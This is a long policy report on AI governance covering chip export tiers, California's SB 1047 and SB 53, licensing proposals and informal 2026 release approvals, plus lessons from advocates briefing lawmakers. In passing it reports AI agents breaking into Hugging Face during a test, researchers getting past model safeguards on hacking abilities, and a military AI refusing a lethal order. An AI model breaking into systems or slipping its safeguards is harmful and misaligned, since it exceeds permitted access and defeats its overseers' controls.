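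Most of the faults were in the numbers and the list of countries. BIS had invited comments until May 15, and officials could have promoted Poland and reduced the exemption without changing the structure. They made a political choice to scrap the structure because they preferred to negotiate with each country separately, using chips as a bargaining tool. But the complexity would have been a problem under any president, and nobody knows how well BIS would have coped, because the rule never operated.

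Security agreements between governments, which were optional under the rule, became the main approach. The quotas have not returned, but eighteen months after dropping the tiers, Commerce again required licences for advanced chips going to Singapore, Malaysia and four other countries.

### California's SB 1047

State Senator Scott Wiener, a San Francisco Democrat, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. Its sponsors included the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, which later supported the Chip Security Act. The final version covered models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations at a cost above $100 million. By outside estimates, GPT-4, then among the best models available, used roughly a fifth of that computation, so the bill was aimed at the next generation.

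Before training such a model, a developer would have had to write a safety plan, protect the weights from theft and be able to shut the model down completely. It could not have released a model that posed an unreasonable risk of "critical harm", such as mass casualties or a cyberattack causing at least $500 million in damage. Outside auditors would have checked compliance every year. If a violation led to serious harm or an imminent threat, the state's attorney general could have sought a penalty of up to 10 percent of the cost of the computing used to train the model, and 30 percent for later violations.

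#### The amendments

Wiener changed the bill repeatedly. An early version would have required developers to certify their safety measures under penalty of perjury, which let opponents tell start-up founders that they might go to prison. It would also have created a new state regulator and let the attorney general sue over weak safety practices before any harm occurred. In August 2024 Wiener removed all of these provisions. He also replaced a duty to give "reasonable assurance" of safety with a duty to take "reasonable care", a standard that courts already apply in negligence cases.

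Other changes dealt with open-weight models, which anyone can download and alter. A developer can't shut down a copy on someone else's computer, so the shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled. If another company spent at least $10 million and used enough computation on further training, it became responsible for the result.

Anthropic had asked for several of the August changes, and afterwards told Governor Gavin Newsom that the bill's benefits probably outweighed its costs. Elon Musk supported the bill. OpenAI, Google, Meta and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz remained opposed. OpenAI argued that Congress should regulate frontier models instead. Wiener replied that the company's letter hadn't criticized any of the bill's provisions.

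The bill also divided Democrats. The state Senate first passed it 32 to 1, and it cleared the Assembly easily. But eight California Democrats in the US House asked Newsom to veto it, and Nancy Pelosi, the former Speaker, called it ill-informed. Zoe Lofgren, whose district includes part of Silicon Valley, objected that the bill relied on safety standards that didn't exist yet. Their opposition made a veto easier for Newsom to defend within his own party.

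Leicht (2024), in *The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy*, observed that the critics had mostly kept up their opposition despite "substantive concessions". He thought rules for future dangers have a structural problem in that companies notice the paperwork immediately while nobody's life visibly improves. He also warned that the critics now knew each other and would organize faster next time.

#### The veto and what followed

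Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. He wrote that it could give the public a false sense of security because it covered only the largest and most expensive models, while smaller, specialized ones might prove as dangerous. He also objected that it did not account for whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He asked a group of academics to advise on a replacement. California's legislature hadn't overridden a veto in more than four decades, so the veto effectively ended the bill.

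Exactly a year later he signed Wiener's next bill, SB 53, which keeps the same computing threshold.

| | SB 1047 as passed | SB 53 |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ operations and $100 million in training cost | Over 10²⁶ operations |
| Who has the main duties | Anyone who trains such a model | Developers with over $500 million in yearly revenue |
| Safety plan | Write, publish in redacted form and follow | Publish and follow |
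| Full shutdown | Required | Not required |
| Outside audit | Every year | Not required |
| Reporting a serious incident | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are at risk |
| Largest penalty | 10 percent of training compute cost, then 30 percent | $1 million per violation |

Newsom signed SB 53 even though it also misses small, dangerous models, so the computing threshold was probably not his decisive objection to SB 1047. SB 53 had smaller penalties and lighter duties. On a model that cost $100 million to train, the first penalty under SB 1047 could have been $10 million, ten times the maximum under SB 53. Anthropic endorsed SB 53, and the other large developers fought it much less than they had fought SB 1047.

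The comparison is imperfect. By September 2025 Newsom also had his experts' report, which favoured transparency, and the US Senate had voted down the moratorium on state AI laws. A bad threshold also does less damage in a disclosure law, where covering the wrong company creates some unnecessary paperwork. His criticism could have been sincere without being the reason for the veto.

SB 1047's computing threshold was an imperfect but repairable design. A few months after the veto, the Chinese developer DeepSeek released strong models that had used far less computation than the threshold, which supports Newsom's concern. In *Comments on the Draft Report of the Joint California Policy Working Group*, LawAI told Newsom's expert group that computing thresholds are an excellent first filter but work best alongside tests of what a model can do. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation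 in Frontier AI Governance*, argued that laws should cover large developers instead of particular models. SB 53's revenue test and the FRONTIER Act both move some way towards that. The drafters of SB 1047 could have adopted either idea.

Some of the most disputed parts of SB 1047 have reappeared in later bills. The FRONTIER Act includes outside audits. The AI Kill Switch Act, introduced in July 2026 by Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, would require developers to be able to shut their systems down. According to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026), it covers systems that cost over $100 million in computing to train, the same threshold as SB 1047, and that earned their operator at least $500 million in the previous year. The Department of Homeland Security could order a shutdown, and defying an emergency order would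 carry penalties of up to $20 million a day.

Lieu and Moran introduced the bill two days after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. But the bill covers only systems offered to third parties and excludes incidents inside structured tests. The break-in began during a test and involved an unreleased model, so the bill might not have applied to the event that prompted it. This drafting fault is unrelated to the politics, and the sponsors could correct it in a sentence or two.

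Leicht's prediction about the opponents was only partly right. They organized again, with far more money, and the industry then campaigned for federal preemption. But California passed a frontier AI law at the next attempt, and Wiener won election to Congress in November 2026.

### Licensing proposals in 2023 and 2024

Licensing reverses the usual order of regulation by requiring a developer to get government permission first, as a drug company does. Under SB 1047, a developer would have judged its own model and answered for the result later.

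In May 2023 Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, asked a Senate Judiciary subcommittee for an agency that would license AI work above a certain level of capability and could revoke the licence of a company that broke its safety standards. Outside experts would test models for dangerous abilities, such as copying themselves to other computers. The psychologist Gary Marcus also wanted review before release, but Christina Montgomery of IBM argued that the government should regulate risky uses instead of the technology.

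The subcommittee's leaders, Democrat Richard Blumenthal and Republican Josh Hawley, published a framework that September. An independent body would license and audit companies that built sophisticated general-purpose models or used AI in high-risk situations such as facial recognition, and people harmed by AI could sue. The document was about a page long and did not specify the threshold, the tests or the budget.

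In April 2024 the Center for AI Policy, a Washington advocacy group that has since closed, supplied much of this detail in a model bill, the Responsible Advanced Artificial Intelligence Act. The bill would have sorted AI systems by level of concern, mainly according to the computation used to train them. Developers of high-concern systems would have needed permits to train them, keep their weights and release them. Developers of narrow tools such as weather models could have used a short form to get a quick exemption. A new agency would have kept a register of advanced chips and could have halted AI work in an emergency.

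No member of Congress introduced the model bill. Blumenthal and Hawley didn't turn their licensing framework into legislation in that Congress either, though they introduced a narrower bill to deny AI companies the protection of Section 230. The Senate's bipartisan AI roadmap of May 2024 recommended billions of dollars for research but did not recommend licensing. That December, two weeks before the Congress ended, a group led by Mitt Romney, a Utah Republican, introduced a bill to let a Commerce Department office block dangerous models.

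#### Who would have paid, and who objected

The large developers could have afforded a licence, but smaller companies and publishers of open-weight models would have found one harder to get, so Altman's proposal looked like a way to keep competitors out. Leicht noted that when rules matched the leading developers' own safety plans, civil society groups criticized those rules as regulatory capture. Companies that wanted no regulation made the same accusation. A licensing bill therefore attracted suspicion from both the left and the right. Altman, the best-known industry supporter of licensing, also proved undependable, and by May 2025 he was telling senators that requiring government approval before release would be disastrous for America's lead.

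No event had roused the public either. Advocates often used AI-assisted biological weapons as an example of the risk. Leicht reports that some officials came to see that threat as more urgent than the evidence then justified, and that advocates lost credibility when studies suggested that existing models gave little help in making such weapons.

The proposals also lacked a standard for deciding which models were safe enough, which was a serious gap. Drug regulators have established methods for judging whether a medicine is safe enough, but in 2023 nobody had a reliable test for AI models, so an agency would have had to approve or refuse them largely on its own judgment. The Center for AI Policy's tiers determined who had to apply, which is easier to define than who should pass. A senator with no political objections could therefore reasonably have rejected the proposals. But the gap doesn't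 fully explain why they failed, because Congress often tells agencies to develop standards that don't yet exist, and in this case it didn't fund anyone to start developing them.

In September 2025, Hawley and Blumenthal introduced another bill, which would bar companies from releasing advanced models unless they took part in an Energy Department testing programme. Congress hasn't passed that bill either. By then the administration had declared its opposition to burdensome AI regulation, and hardly anyone expected it to be the first administration to require a licence for an AI model.

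### Did the US start licensing models in 2026?

The voluntary review in Trump's June 2 executive order lets developers work with the government to choose the "trusted partners" that get early access to a powerful model. Ten days after he signed the order, Commerce sent Anthropic a letter requiring a licence for foreign access to Mythos and Fable.

According to Mayer Brown, an American company had reportedly warned senior officials that researchers could get past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities. Anthropic said it couldn't block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched the models off for everyone.

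Commerce then relaxed the requirement in stages. On June 26 it exempted certain trusted partners that used Mythos 5, along with Anthropic's own foreign employees. It lifted the restrictions on Fable 5 on June 30, and users everywhere regained access on July 1, according to Center for AI Safety's *AISN #76*. Anthropic agreed to conditions that, according to the law firm Steptoe, included looking for its own security flaws, coordinating future launches with the government and reporting malicious use. Commerce's AI laboratory had also tested Anthropic's new safety filter.

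The government asked OpenAI to limit the release of GPT-5.6 but did not order it to. On June 26 OpenAI released the model to a small group of companies and told the government who they were. Altman wrote that he had planned to open it to everyone. On July 8 Axios reported that the administration had given the company the "green light" for a broad launch. In mid-July two people familiar with the matter told CNBC that the administration was now deciding which organizations could use new frontier models. A White House official denied that the administration approved private companies' releases (*The Trump administration is now dictating access to frontier AI models*, 2026).

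#### The case for calling it licensing

Fortune (2026) wrote that the US was operating "essentially a licensing regime". Leicht calls it licensing "by executive fiat". Transformer's *Government control of AI has begun* quotes Dean Ball, the former White House adviser who wrote the paper with Ramakrishnan, calling it informal and "highly improvised". *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from the left-leaning Center for American Progress, makes the fullest argument. Its author, Adam Conner, accepts that no single step amounts to licensing but argues that the steps do together, because when officials asked OpenAI to limit its launch, the company had just seen what Commerce did to Anthropic.

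The Congressional Research Service's *Controlling Advanced Artificial Intelligence* (2026) says the June order expands voluntary oversight but does not establish formal licensing, and notes that major developers could decline to take part. Just Security argued that the administration needed an existing or new statute to require permits lawfully, and that courts would immediately block an attempt without plausible legal backing.

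The letter to Anthropic cited a statute, but Mayer Brown doubts that the statute authorises the licence requirement. BIS had said in three advisory opinions between 2009 and 2014 that using software remotely isn't an export. Congress was considering a bill to give BIS power over remote access, which suggests that lawmakers thought it had none. One of the letter's two legal grounds concerned military intelligence in countries such as China and Russia, but the requirement covered foreigners from every country. An Anthropic customer with employees in Canada sued. Commerce dropped the requirement after 18 days, so a court had little time to rule.

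The differences are easier to see side by side.

| | Licensing as proposed in 2023 and 2024 | Commerce's letter to Anthropic | OpenAI's limited release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal basis | A new law | Export-control law, disputed | None, only a request |
| Who needs permission | Every developer above a threshold | One company | Any company that officials ask |
| Published criteria | Yes, once the agency wrote them | No | No |
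| Cost of refusing | Fines or loss of the licence | Export-control penalties | Unknown, perhaps a similar letter |
| Way to challenge a decision | Through the agency and the courts | A lawsuit | No formal decision to challenge |

The word literally fits the letter to Anthropic, because Commerce required a licence. It fits OpenAI's case less well, because OpenAI could legally have refused and may have had other reasons to agree, since it said it wanted to help develop a repeatable process for future releases. "Informal approval before release" better describes what has happened since June. The main thing missing is the protection of a licensing system with published conditions, where a company that meets them can insist on its licence, or sue if an official withholds it for some other reason. A company can't do this when approval depends on an official's goodwill.

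The government's power over Anthropic also depended partly on the company's inability to check users' nationality quickly. With such a check, Anthropic might have kept the models available to Americans. Developers now have a strong reason to build one, and those that do will be harder to control in this way.

#### Was the 2026 version better designed?

The administration's approval process was worse on most points than the plans Congress had ignored. In June, the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) complained that nobody, including the administration, knew what a company had to do to be approved. By September 10, the White House still hadn't released the testing framework it had finished in August, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026). In October, Conner was still asking in *The Many Open Questions* (2026)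 which models the framework covered. He had earlier warned that a president could secretly give one party's campaign early access to a model and refuse it to the other's. There is no evidence that this has happened, but the public would have no obvious way to find out.

The order includes a government benchmark for dangerous capabilities, which the 2023 proposals lacked. *Trump Drew the Right Map for AI Oversight* (2026), from the NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, points out that a mandatory system would need just such a benchmark, even though the order rules out mandatory licensing. The benchmark is a limited foundation because it covers only hacking and outsiders can't inspect it, but it is still more than an agency would have had three years earlier.

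Congress did not pass licensing when safety advocates asked for it, but the executive imposed a version within days of a specific security warning. The administration needed no coalition, and the immediate burden fell on Anthropic, which it was already fighting in court over a defence contract. Transformer blames legislators for moving too slowly after years of warnings, which left officials to improvise. Leicht argued in 2024 that advocates pushed for binding rules too early and should have concentrated on building institutions such as the AI Safety Institute. The events of June partly support both views. A law passed in 2023 would have given Anthropic a procedure and a right of appeal, but it might also have locked in weak early tests. The institute Leicht wanted to strengthen was available to test Anthropic's filter, though it had already lost its lead role.

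Some members of Congress want to write licensing into law. In September 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act. The bill would permanently ban superintelligence and require government authorization to develop advanced models and approval to release them, according to Tom's Guide's *A new bill could ban powerful AI in the US* (2026). Its threshold is 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of SB 1047's. Work on the covered models would stop until a new Department of Artificial Intelligence was fully staffed and had written its safety rules (The Standard's *Democrat calls for AI development pause and superintelligence ban* (2026)). The House and Senate versions are in committee, and a president who rejects mandatory licensing would almost certainly veto them. Even under a sympathetic president, the staffing condition would be risky, because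 a later Congress could prolong the pause for years by refusing to fund the department.

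## What do policy practitioners say newcomers misjudge?

The Center for AI Policy, which wrote the model licensing bill of 2024, began with four volunteers who had no political experience. Its staff learned how Congress works mostly by going there, and some later published what they had learned, including their mistakes. Other advocates who came to politics from AI safety and a few former White House officials have also published lessons. Their warnings to newcomers overlap a good deal, but their experience ranges from 16 years in government to a handful of conversations.

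### What the advice rests on

Tom Kalil has the longest record, counting 16 years in the White House under Presidents Clinton and Obama in his *Policy Entrepreneurship at the White House*. He helped to design, launch and sustain dozens of science and technology initiatives there. Few people with careers like his write down their methods, and according to Renaissance Philanthropy's *Policy Entrepreneurship*, many are too absorbed in the daily work to do so. In 2023 Kalil suggested interviewing officials just as they left government and were free to talk, which led to Statecraft, the newsletter that published *Three Principles for Running a White House Office*.

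One of the officials Statecraft interviewed was Dean Ball, whom it describes as the organizing author of the Trump administration's AI Action Plan. Ball joined the White House in mid-April 2025 and announced on August 11 that he was leaving, according to MeriTalk's *Dean Ball Departs OSTP, Returns to FAI*.

The most detailed accounts of talking to legislators about AI risk come from advocates. Akash Wasil had 50 to 70 meetings with congressional staff in May and June 2023. Jason Green-Lowe, a lawyer with a background in product safety litigation and regulatory compliance, ran the Center for AI Policy, whose staff held 406 congressional meetings in under two years. Leticia García Martínez works for ControlAI, which campaigns against developing superintelligence, and wrote *What We Learned from Briefing 140+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*. It covers 140 first briefings in the United Kingdom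 between September 2024 and February 2026. Legislators themselves attended 126 of them, whereas Wasil mostly met junior and mid-level staff, so the two would naturally form different impressions.

These three also had reasons to describe their work favourably. Green-Lowe published his longest account as an appeal for donations, and ControlAI's funding depends on people believing that its briefings work.

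Some advice rests on much weaker evidence. One essay for people considering careers in AI policy argues that good ideas aren't enough, because lawmakers listen to people and institutions they already trust. Its author says they are a college student who has talked to some staffers. The essay's main example is the 2025 moratorium fight. It claims that the moratorium would surely have passed if Senator Blackburn had accepted the compromise, which no one can know.

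People can also lose track of where advice came from as they pass it on. Alon Torres's (2026) cheat sheet for meetings with Congress includes do's and don'ts from "140+ congressional briefings". He credits ControlAI's material, and 140 is the number of first briefings García Martínez gave in Britain. If these are the same briefings, American volunteers may be preparing to meet congressional aides with advice that worked on members of the House of Lords.

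### Wasil's meetings in 2023

In spring 2023, Wasil was working at the Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, on its response to a Commerce Department request for comments about AI accountability. He wondered how officials would react to a licensing system for advanced AI. He consulted 10 to 20 people in AI governance, the vast majority of whom had never spoken to a congressional staffer. One prominent figure told him not to go.

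He went anyway, and described the trip in a published conversation, Akash and hath's *Speaking to Congressional staffers about AI risk*. He sent a short email to staffers who handled technology and was impressed by how many replied. In a typical meeting he asked whether they had questions, but they usually wanted him to start. He introduced the Center, said he worked on global security risks from advanced AI, outlined his ideas about regulation and then let them talk. Some asked what a large language model was or how many companies were building the most advanced ones. Others asked about deepfakes, or how to regulate without losing to China.

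Wasil had expected people to laugh at the idea of extinction, but few did. Many said they were worried and glad someone else was working on it, but had no plans to do anything themselves. About a tenth of the offices were thinking of introducing AI legislation or playing a central part in someone else's. Two meetings led to introductions to members of Congress. By the end he could name about four staffers, one Republican and three Democrats, who cared a lot about extinction risk and were well placed to help a bill. He thought finding them was probably most of what the trip achieved.

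He was cautious about reading much into the friendly reception, because staffers are supposed to be kind to visitors and would never say he had wasted their time. He put more weight on the minority of cases in which they followed up, for example by sending him a draft or introducing a colleague. The timing also helped, as ChatGPT was a few months old, and he doubted he could have got as many meetings on any other subject.

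### Does a good argument from a stranger persuade?

Wasil, Green-Lowe's group and García Martínez all got meetings by writing to people they didn't know, so a newcomer doesn't need connections to be heard. Their success is also evidence, at least for getting meetings, against one commenter's claim on Wasil's account that policy work demands charisma found in perhaps one person in a hundred. García Martínez says some ControlAI colleagues with technical training have become good at briefing lawmakers, and she compares the skill to tennis, which nobody learns by reading about it.

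Being believed is harder. In *What We Learned from Briefing 70+ Lawmakers on the Threat from AI*, García Martínez (2025) writes that if she says AI poses an extinction risk, the legislator asks how, and she has to prove it without any authority of her own. She instead hands over the one-sentence 2023 statement that called extinction risk from AI a global priority, and points to the signatures of scientists such as Geoffrey Hinton and the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. One in three of the lawmakers she had met by May 2025 agreed to support ControlAI's campaign publicly.

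This is decent evidence that a stranger can gain credibility from other people's reputations. It doesn't show how much the signatures add, because she reports no results for briefings without them, and she also brings opinion polls and press articles. Some legislators suspect the chief executives of talking up their own products. She replies that independent scientists and former employees have given the same warning, and that some of them gave up valuable shares to do so.

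Support from other organizations matters as much as expert signatures. According to Green-Lowe, one of the most common questions from congressional offices was what some other group thought of his proposal. Most offices want to back only bills that have a good chance of passing, which depends on who is for and against them. A researcher can't answer that question from the technical literature, but the Center's staff could because they had regular contact with industry, open-source developers, copyright owners and critics of AI companies, including some who disagreed with them.

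Persuading someone that the danger is real also does not make them a supporter. Ball is one of the best-known sceptics of AI regulation, yet he told the podcast host Robert Wiblin that some form of superintelligence is very likely within 20 years and that AI-assisted bioweapons research is a real threat. An advocate who tried to convince him of the risk would be arguing a point he already accepts.

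### A paper, a page or a bill?

Wasil's response to the Commerce Department was more than 20 pages long, and he later said he should have written something much shorter. About halfway through the trip, he began carrying a one-page summary. In Britain, García Martínez found that members of the House of Commons usually had three to five staff, many of them busy with constituents' problems, while some members of the House of Lords had none.

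Green-Lowe has guessed that the average congressional staffer has 20 to 30 minutes a year to think about AI. That is hard to reconcile with his claim that his team held 30-minute meetings about once a quarter with most of the people responsible for AI policy in both chambers. The second claim also can't be quite right, because the Center's 406 meetings average roughly 50 a quarter and Congress has 535 members' offices. More likely, the AI staff in a few dozen offices spent several hours a year on the subject and many others spent almost none.

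Long papers can still help get meetings, as Green-Lowe found that staffers were more willing to meet if they had seen the Center in the news or read its papers. In meetings, they wanted something they could act on. Staffers repeatedly asked Wasil whether he had draft legislation, and he didn't. A British legislator stopped García Martínez halfway through a briefing to ask, "Alright, but what can I do about it?" García Martínez now mentions possible next steps much earlier. ControlAI's request to add a name to a statement probably succeeds partly because it is small.

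In *The Magic Laptop Thought Experiment*, Kalil suggests making a request specific by imagining a laptop that makes any press release written on it come true. The writer supplies a headline, some context and a description of who is agreeing to do what. A typical technical proposal doesn't include any such agreement.

A paper might say, for example, that the government could require owners of advanced chips to register their location. Green-Lowe would rather it said that the Department of Energy should hire three full-time agents to collect and analyse annual reports on every H100 and A100. Three agents may be far too few, and Energy may be the wrong department, but an official can correct those details more easily than a vague suggestion.

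While drafting, the Center's staff also ran into questions they hadn't considered. Offices kept asking which department would house the new regulator, so the staff studied the Departments of Commerce, Energy and Homeland Security. NIST employees told them the agency did not want to enforce anything, and the staff concluded that Commerce would need a new office. Mitt Romney's December 2024 bill also proposed a new office in Commerce.

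But no member sponsored the Center's model bill, even though its text was complete. The staff had more success with other people's bills. According to Green-Lowe, three senior members' offices accepted changes to their own drafts, such as giving a safety office more power or protecting its officials' financial independence. He didn't name the offices because of Washington etiquette, so outsiders can't check the claim. None of the bills passed. Several offices also invited proposals for the annual defence and spending bills, and the Center submitted 15. Bill text seems to help most when an office has already decided to do something.

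#### Eleven orphaned policies

In 2025 Green-Lowe listed eleven policies that he called orphaned, because people had proposed them but nobody had worked them out in full and taken them to someone with the power to act. Researchers had suggested in 2020 that AI companies promise to share windfall profits with the rest of humanity, but had not written the clause that a company would add to its charter. Another group proposed in 2021 that the Justice Department promise not to prosecute AI companies for agreeing on safety standards, but nobody had drafted the letter for an official to sign. The list also included compulsory insurance for developers, though nobody had worked out a minimum amount, and an international hotline for AI emergencies, though nobody had decided who would answer it.

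He described the list as illustrative, and the lack of a draft wasn't always the main obstacle. By 2026 OpenAI, which stood to gain, was lobbying for antitrust protection for competitors that share information, a measure similar to the waiver on the list. The list also included monitoring of AI chips, although Senator Cotton had already introduced the Chip Security Act. Green-Lowe complained that the bill didn't explain how location checks would work, and the House drafters spent the next year working on that.

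### The member and the committee

The same commenter pointed out that Wasil had described dozens of congressional meetings without once using the words "committee" or "chair". The commenter was not a policy veteran, and by their own account an attempt to work on AI policy in Washington from 2018 had gone badly. The criticism is still fair, because members with little influence are the easiest to meet and their staff are practised at making visitors feel heard. Wasil agreed that a bill needs a supportive chair, and added that it also needs at least one committee member who treats it as a priority, because many bills die when nobody on the committee pushes them.

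The chip bills support both of them. The last thing negotiators needed before putting the chip measures into the 2026 defence bill was the agreement of Tim Scott, who chaired the Senate Banking Committee. But a chair's support isn't always enough. Roger Wicker, who chaired the Armed Services Committee, put the GAIN AI Act into the Senate's bill in 2025, and negotiators left it out of the final version. Someone also has to write the bill first, and that person need not be a chair. Lori Trahan, who was in the minority party and so chaired nothing, co-wrote the FRONTIER Act.

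García Martínez's figures also need careful interpretation. Of the people she briefed, 42 percent were in the House of Commons, 35 percent were in the House of Lords and 22 percent were in the Scottish, Welsh or Northern Irish legislatures, which have no vote in Westminster. More than 100 legislators have supported the campaign, but ministers control most of the parliamentary timetable and can ignore a statement signed by people outside the government.

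ControlAI has gone somewhat further than collecting signatures. *How Effective is ControlAI's Parliamentary Outreach* describes an amendment, co-sponsored by 11 Labour, Conservative and Plaid Cymru MPs, that would create binding powers over catastrophic AI risk. The House of Commons had not considered the amendment when the evaluation appeared. Tabling an amendment is easy for an MP, so its main value for now is the publicity and the list of names.

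### Allies in one party

Green-Lowe thought that newcomers from places like Berkeley, where nine in ten voters chose Kamala Harris, often don't notice how partisan they sound. He estimated that about four hours of training per person could fix most of this, mainly by getting people to stop comparing AI with global warming and COVID. The Center also hired from both parties and preferred bills with bipartisan sponsors. In April 2025 it rewrote its model bill to rely more on private auditors and less on a government agency, which he expected Republicans to like better.

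García Martínez found less difference between British parties' reactions than expected. Legislators' backgrounds mattered more than their party, such as whether they had studied computer science, worked on environmental problems or had a child in the technology industry. But British parties hadn't yet taken sides on the subject. Party matters more once a bill names who will pay and which government will enforce it, as the fight over preemption in Washington showed.

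Allies in one party may be enough for an executive order or a reconciliation bill, but not for most other bills. Access to one administration is also easy to lose. *Top Pentagon official blasts OpenAI's Dean Ball* (Axios, 2026) reports that a senior Pentagon official attacked Ball's views on regulation less than a year after he left the White House. By then Ball worked for OpenAI, and Axios thought the quarrel might complicate the company's relations with the government.

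### After the announcement

Asked on a Lawfare podcast why he was leaving so soon after the AI Action Plan appeared, Ball said that implementation was "an entirely separate skillset" that he didn't have. This was unusually candid, and many researchers who write proposals lack the same skillset. The plan's announcement was useful, since Bill Huizenga later cited the plan in support of the Chip Security Act, but it took a member of Congress to act on it, and there was still no rule by December 2026.

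Green-Lowe reached the same view in his earlier work as a litigator, where he learned how many loopholes can keep a law from changing what people do. The evidence supports practitioners more clearly on this point than on any other. The review that found no public record of agencies carrying out most of their binding AI requirements is better evidence than anyone's recollections.

Advocates can make the same mistake with meetings. García Martínez stresses relationships and describes a colleague who let an MP queue for his coffee at a busy moment because rushing off would have made them look like salespeople. But 140 of the 150 or so meetings she reports were first briefings. ControlAI was trying to reach as many legislators as possible, which is a reasonable use of a small team but leaves less time to help any of them with a bill.

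### How plainly to talk about extinction

Practitioners disagree most about how to present catastrophic risk. In 2023 Wasil mentioned loss of control over AI as one of several dangers and rarely made it his main point. He later wished he had emphasized it more. He thought the AI safety community in Washington discouraged people from saying what they believed, although he accepted that some of its members would lose influence if they were completely direct.

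García Martínez's experience supports speaking plainly. When ControlAI first showed its statement to a few MPs and staffers, they all told her that nobody would sign anything containing the word "extinction". She kept the word, and more than 100 legislators signed. She advises asking how many people are behind a piece of feedback before acting on it, and demanding much more evidence before giving up a central message.

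Green-Lowe also talked openly about catastrophe, but he would not ask for a ban. Staffers responded to talk of a pause or ban on superintelligence research with "blank stares and a rapid end to the meeting", but they invited him back when he proposed compulsory audits.

| Campaign | How it described the danger | What it asked for | What followed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wasil, US, 2023 | Global security risks, including extinction | Licensing of advanced AI | About four strong allies among staff |
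| Center for AI Policy, US, 2023 to 2025 | Catastrophic risk | Compulsory audits, with power to block a release | Return meetings and edits to three bills, none enacted |
| ControlAI, UK, from 2024 | Extinction, in the first sentence | Binding rules for the most powerful AI, later a ban on superintelligence | Over 100 signatures and debates in the House of Lords |
| ControlAI, US, from mid-2025 | Extinction | A worldwide ban on superintelligence | Over 100 members and staff briefed |

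Green-Lowe and García Martínez contradict each other less than they seem to. Her statement mentions extinction but calls only for binding regulation, without specifying its contents, whereas he found that a particular request ended the conversation. They also worked in different countries, and she wanted a signature from the meeting, while he wanted help with legislation.

The last row is the closest thing to a test of his claim. ControlAI reports that its American staff have briefed over 100 members of Congress and their staff on the case for a worldwide ban since mid-2025. That shows the subject no longer prevents a meeting, if it ever did, but the count doesn't show how many people agreed.

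Congress has also changed since Green-Lowe wrote. *Lawmakers gathered quietly to talk about AI* (2026), from Rep. Min's office, reports that each member at a subcommittee roundtable in April 2026 described their own fears about AI, and that the discussion turned existential. Their worries included federal workers giving sensitive data to chatbots, fake pornography, and military AI that refused a lethal order on moral grounds. In September, Senator Sanders and Representative Casar proposed a ban on superintelligence, which shows that such a bill can now find sponsors.

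#### The case for leading with something else

The student's essay disagrees with García Martínez and argues that focusing only on extinction is counterproductive. It advises AI safety advocates to help with deepfakes, misinformation and children's online safety first, because politicians already care about these issues and will come to trust people who help. Some evidence in earlier sections fits this advice. The argument that moved Blackburn was about children, and the Chip Security Act cleared its committee as a measure against China's military.

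Support won in this way may not extend to catastrophic risk. Leicht complained that the other members of the alliance that beat the moratorium would never trade state laws for protection against disasters. García Martínez warns that legislators compare notes, so an advocate who changes the message for each audience will lose their trust. The two approaches are compatible up to a point. An advocate can open with chip smuggling because the office works on it, and still give a straight answer when asked what worries them most. Overstating the evidence does damage under either approach, as advocates found when early studies of AI and biological weapons failed to support their claims.

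### Why the Center for AI Policy closed

The Center ran out of money in 2025. Green-Lowe wrote in his appeal that it would have to shut within 30 days unless new donors appeared, and it did shut. He listed its output, including the 406 meetings, 20 events, 46 press appearances and the only public endorsement of a bill to fund checks on buyers of synthetic DNA. It did this with about six full-time staff on average.

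In a later online discussion, Green-Lowe gave several explanations for the loss of funding. He wrote that a co-founder had lost interest, mostly for private reasons, and that donors concerned with existential risk had read far too much into it. He also thought these donors lacked formal criteria for making grants.

A former colleague was harder on the Center, saying that it had hired too quickly and put people in jobs that didn't suit them, that its staff disagreed about strategy, and that two founding members left early. People familiar with the donors said that the Center's own faults mattered more than any general dislike of advocacy. The Center also faced legal obstacles. Its tax status let it lobby freely but meant that American donors couldn't deduct their gifts, and many foundations can't give to such groups.

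Some of the mistakes are ones that practitioners warn about. The founders had to learn politics on the job, and most of the original volunteers left soon after the first professional hires at the end of 2023. The later team included three people who had each spent at least a decade working on or around Capitol Hill, but it reached full strength only in January 2025, a few months before the money ran out. So it is hard to say whether experienced staff would have done better with the same programme. Green-Lowe expected the work to produce results only when Congress was ready to act, perhaps after a disaster, and the Center no longer existed by the time of the FRONTIER Act.

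### Three researchers for every advocate

While the Center was still looking for money, Green-Lowe had also estimated that American AI governance had at least three researchers for every advocate. He argued that the ratio should be reversed, because the main problem is the incentives of AI companies, and changing those takes political effort. Going by public job titles, he counted fellows and policy analysts as researchers, and staff in government relations, communications and outreach as advocates. He divided managers according to the people they supervised.

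Green-Lowe's estimate is reasonable as a rough count, but job titles mislead in both directions. A policy analyst may spend half the week briefing congressional staff, and the count misses anyone who keeps quiet about working on AI. His former colleague thought five to one was closer. Neither figure shows what the right ratio would be, and Green-Lowe was raising money for an advocacy group when he published his. García Martínez agrees that advocacy needs more money but doesn't think the ratio itself deserves much attention.

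Readers of Wasil's account disagreed over whether AI governance was short of ideas or of people to carry them out. One thought it had always lacked people and that research wasn't holding anything up. Another replied that until recently the field had very few requests to make of government, and knew of someone who had been gaining influence inside government but quit because the AI governance community had nothing concrete to ask for. Wasil thought most of the published proposals were still too general. Green-Lowe's account of 2023 supports both sides. Congress was alarmed that spring, he wrote, but the AI safety movement had neither a concrete policy to offer nor a political network to support one.

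That suggests too little work goes into turning research into policy text and finding out who would accept it. Researchers can write the text without changing jobs, and advocates need a specific proposal before they can ask for support.

### Would a mass movement help?

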